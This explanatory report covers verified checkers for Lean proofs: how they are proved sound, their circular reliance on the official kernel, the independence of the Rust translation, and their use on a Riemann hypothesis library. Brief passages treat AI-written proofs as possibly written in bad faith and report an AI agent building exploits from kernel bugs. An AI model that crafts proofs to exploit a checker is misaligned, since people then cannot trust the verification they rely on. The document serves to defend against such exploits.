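- If it concludes that e has type t, then [e] ∈ [t], where ∈ means "is a member of".

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A soundness proof interprets each type as a set and uses the invariant that every expression the checker accepts is a member of its type's set. False corresponds to the empty set, so no proof of False can satisfy the invariant. If every step of the checker preserves the invariant, no sequence of steps can end in a proof of False.

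The first attempt, also written with Claude, was a modified version of nanoda that had to justify every step in set theory each time it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner gave it up because it was too slow. Part of the extra work came from steps that look trivial, such as replacing "double 3" with 3 + 3. In set theory, this step is valid only if 3 is among the inputs that the doubling function accepts. Knowing that "double 3" is a number does not establish this, because set theory can assign a value even when a function is applied to an input it doesn't accept. The program therefore had to work out the types again before each such step. Con-leche has a general proof about its algorithm, so it doesn't have to produce a set-theoretic proof for each theorem it checks.

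### Why the proof needs an assumption

A better proof cannot remove the condition that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic allows, an unconditional version of its theorem would be a proof in Lean that Lean is consistent. Such a proof could exist only if Lean were inconsistent.

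The assumption also has to be a strong one. Lean has an endless series of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types, and each needs a set large enough that the usual ways of building sets never lead outside it. The standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, do not prove that such sets exist. Mathematicians add this as a further axiom about "inaccessible cardinals". Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gives a machine-checked proof that even a small part of Lean's logic is stronger than ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. With two universes and the rule that every statement is either true or false, Lean proves that ZF is consistent. ZF is therefore too weak to vouch for Lean:

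1. Suppose ZF contained a contradiction. Lean could verify that contradiction, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation.
2. Lean also proves that ZF contains none, so Lean would be inconsistent too.
3. Hence, if Lean is consistent, so is ZF. If ZF could prove that Lean is consistent, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless ZF is inconsistent.

The stronger assumption adds no new risk for someone who already relies on Lean. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites an earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. If that set theory contained a contradiction, Lean's logic would too, and its proofs would be worthless whichever program checked them.

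Bresolin and Mamino add that the two systems prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of them. This matters for software because a consistent system can still prove that a program stops when it doesn't. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops when it finds one will run forever if ZFC is consistent. But in that case ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is also consistent, and it proves that the program stops. Since a claim that a program stops can be written as a statement about natural numbers, their result means that Lean proves such a claim only if the set theory does too.

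### The circle through the official kernel

Con-leche is supposed to back up Lean's official kernel, but that kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in the kernel could have let it accept an invalid proof that con-leche is correct. Running con-leche on its own proof would not rule this out, because a checker that accepted everything would accept that proof too. A proof in an unrelated system would be better evidence, since a bug in Lean's kernel could not affect it.

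Although the proof is circular, it greatly reduces how much users must rely on the official kernel. Without con-leche, they need the kernel to be right about every proof they receive, including one written to exploit a newly discovered bug. Users of con-leche need the kernel to have been right only about con-leche's own correctness proof, which is public and does not change in response to new bugs, so anyone can recheck it with a repaired kernel or an unrelated one.

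An accidental error is also unlikely, because most of the summer's bugs required malformed definitions, which someone writing a proof in good faith has no reason to include. But Claude wrote this proof, so users can't assume it was written in good faith. Breitner's supervision reduces that risk, and checking the proof with several kernels would too. If the theorem were false, con-leche would have to contain a bug, and the people who attack Lean's checkers could find it by looking for a false proof that con-leche accepts.

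### con-ron and the argument from two compilers

Like lean-zip, con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which its proof does not cover. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust program, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that any remaining fault in con-leche is probably in Lean's compiler or runtime, and that Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same fault. A proof that passes both checkers would then be safe from this kind of bug.

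The Lean Language Reference, for example, lists a fix for a bug in how Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory. The count is 32 bits, so a program that created enough references to an object could make the count wrap round and corrupt the object. Such a fault could cause con-leche to give a wrong answer even though its algorithm is correct. Con-ron would be unaffected because it does not run on Lean's runtime.

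The two programs have less independence in other respects:

| Possible fault | con-leche | con-ron |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler or runtime | Affected | Unaffected |
| Aeneas, or the parts of Rust's compiler specific to Rust | Unaffected | Affected |
| LLVM, a code generator used for both languages | Affected | Affected |
| A false or badly stated theorem about con-leche | Affected | Affected |
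| An inconsistent set theory | Affected | Affected |
| The tool that exports proofs from Lean | Affected | Affected |
| Faulty memory in the computer | Affected | Affected, if it runs on the same computer |

LLVM is on the list because Lean translates its programs into C, which Lean's standard distribution compiles with Clang. Clang and the Rust compiler both use LLVM for final optimization and to generate machine code. A bug in LLVM could therefore affect both checkers, though it would have to make both accept the same false proof.

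Aeneas adds its own assumption by relying on Rust's compiler for memory safety instead of proving it, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

Even a small shared risk can cancel most of the benefit of a second checker. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting some false proof. If the causes were independent, the chance that both would accept it would be 1 in a million. If a tenth of each checker's risk came from a shared cause, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. This calculation applies only to accidents, because an attacker can keep searching until one proof passes both checkers, as the Collatz proof did.

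Con-ron also gives no protection against a mistake in con-leche's algorithm, because it is proved to copy that algorithm. To guard against such a mistake, users need a checker with a different design, such as nanoda. Events in 2026 support having both proved checkers and independently designed ones. The Lean Language Reference reports that an OpenAI agent built two exploits from the official kernel's faulty shortcut for comparing expressions, and that nanoda caught both. But nanoda shared another of the kernel's mistakes. A proof of correctness addresses shared mistakes directly, since it doesn't depend on two programmers making different errors.

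### lean4lean and the collection of rival checkers

The older attempt to verify a Lean checker is Mario Carneiro's lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that the problem once seemed less urgent because nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel in the history of Lean 3, the previous version. Carneiro had also given a pen-and-paper proof that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

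Lean4lean is more ambitious than con-leche. Carneiro is writing a formal definition of Lean's type theory and proving that the checker implements it, while con-leche's theorem goes directly from acceptance to a model in set theory. Once finished, lean4lean would provide the precise definition of its logic that Lean has lacked. It would also be more informative about the official kernel, because its code closely follows the C++ version. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the Collatz bug, which lean4lean shared, when he tried to complete the proof for inductive types.

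In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. On 3 December, Breitner mentioned rumours that the missing theory had been finished, but only by AI, and had not yet been published.

Lean's developers released the command `lake check` on 12 October, according to the release list in Lean (2026). By default, it rechecks the exported proofs in a sandbox using a version of the official kernel without the software around it, so it can miss a bug in the kernel's own rules. It runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron only if the user adds the option `--paranoid`.

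By December, the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 checkers, most of which have no proof of correctness. De Moura wants users to be able to plug any of them into `lake check`.

Con-leche's proof also helps check changes to Lean itself. As Arthur Adjedj simplifies the official kernel's rules, Breitner reviews each change, makes sure con-leche adopts it, and repairs the proof. If a new rule allowed a contradiction, the repair should fail before the rule reached users.

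### Verified checkers for other systems

Con-leche is the first proved checker for Lean, but other proof assistants had proved checkers earlier. The proof of Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, extends to the machine code, which con-leche's does not. Candle's developers built it with CakeML, a verified compiler, so users don't have to trust the compiler. They did the proof in a separate proof assistant, HOL4, though it uses essentially the same logic, and they had to assume a sufficiently strong set theory. The task was easier than it would be for Lean because HOL Light's logic is much simpler and its kernel has no built-in inductive types.

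MetaRocq is closer to con-leche. It includes a checker for the core of Rocq's logic that is proved correct in Rocq itself, so the proof is circular in the same way. Its developers assumed that every calculation in that logic eventually ends, which implies that the logic is consistent. They also proved that the checker accepts every valid proof in the part of Rocq it covers. De Moura reports no such theorem for con-leche.

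MetaRocq matters for software because Claude's no-crash proofs and the original xv6 proof are written in Rocq, so a verified checker for Lean cannot check them. The xv6 project also has a Lean translation, which con-leche could in principle check.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The first large use of con-leche came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland used Claude Code to run a series of checks the same day. The results in the table come from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

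| Checker | Result by that evening | Time |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Not stated |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Not stated |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | One thread only |
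| con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined | Not stated |

The last row is a practical example of what con-leche's theorem leaves out. The versions of both verified checkers in Lean 4.36, then four days old, did not support one kind of inductive type that the proof used. Both reported that they could not check the proof, without rejecting it. This is the safe way for a checker to fail, but users with only the standard release could not get an answer from either one. The newest con-leche supported the type. Five of the files also exceeded lean4lean's limit on the length of a calculation and passed once Sutherland raised it.

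Con-leche was more than eight times faster than nanoda while using fewer threads. One of its modes compared the proved theorems with a separate file of trusted statements, which confirmed that the library proves Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day. By then con-ron and the official kernel had accepted the exported proof too, and dozens of people had compiled the library and produced the same export file. The communities judged that the proof passed all four tests that Buzzard had set out on the Xena Project blog nine days earlier. They cited the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron in answer to the worry that the 17 million lines might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic.

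Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a couple of lines using the library's definitions. Few software specifications are as short or as well reviewed, so the same checks would give less assurance about a program.

### Tens of millions of lines

The exported Riemann proof is 61.6 gigabytes of text, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. De Moura reports proposals for mathematical libraries of over a billion lines, while the 50-million-line project already strains external checkers.

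If size and time grew in proportion to the number of lines, a billion-line library would produce an export of about 3.6 terabytes. Con-leche would check it in roughly three hours on the same machine, which is acceptable, but would need about three terabytes of memory, which few computers have. Storing and loading the proofs would therefore be harder than checking them.

A verified program must be checked again after every update, and exporting the whole development each time is wasteful when only a few functions have changed. De Moura's team is working on a more compact binary format and on external checkers that recheck only what is new.
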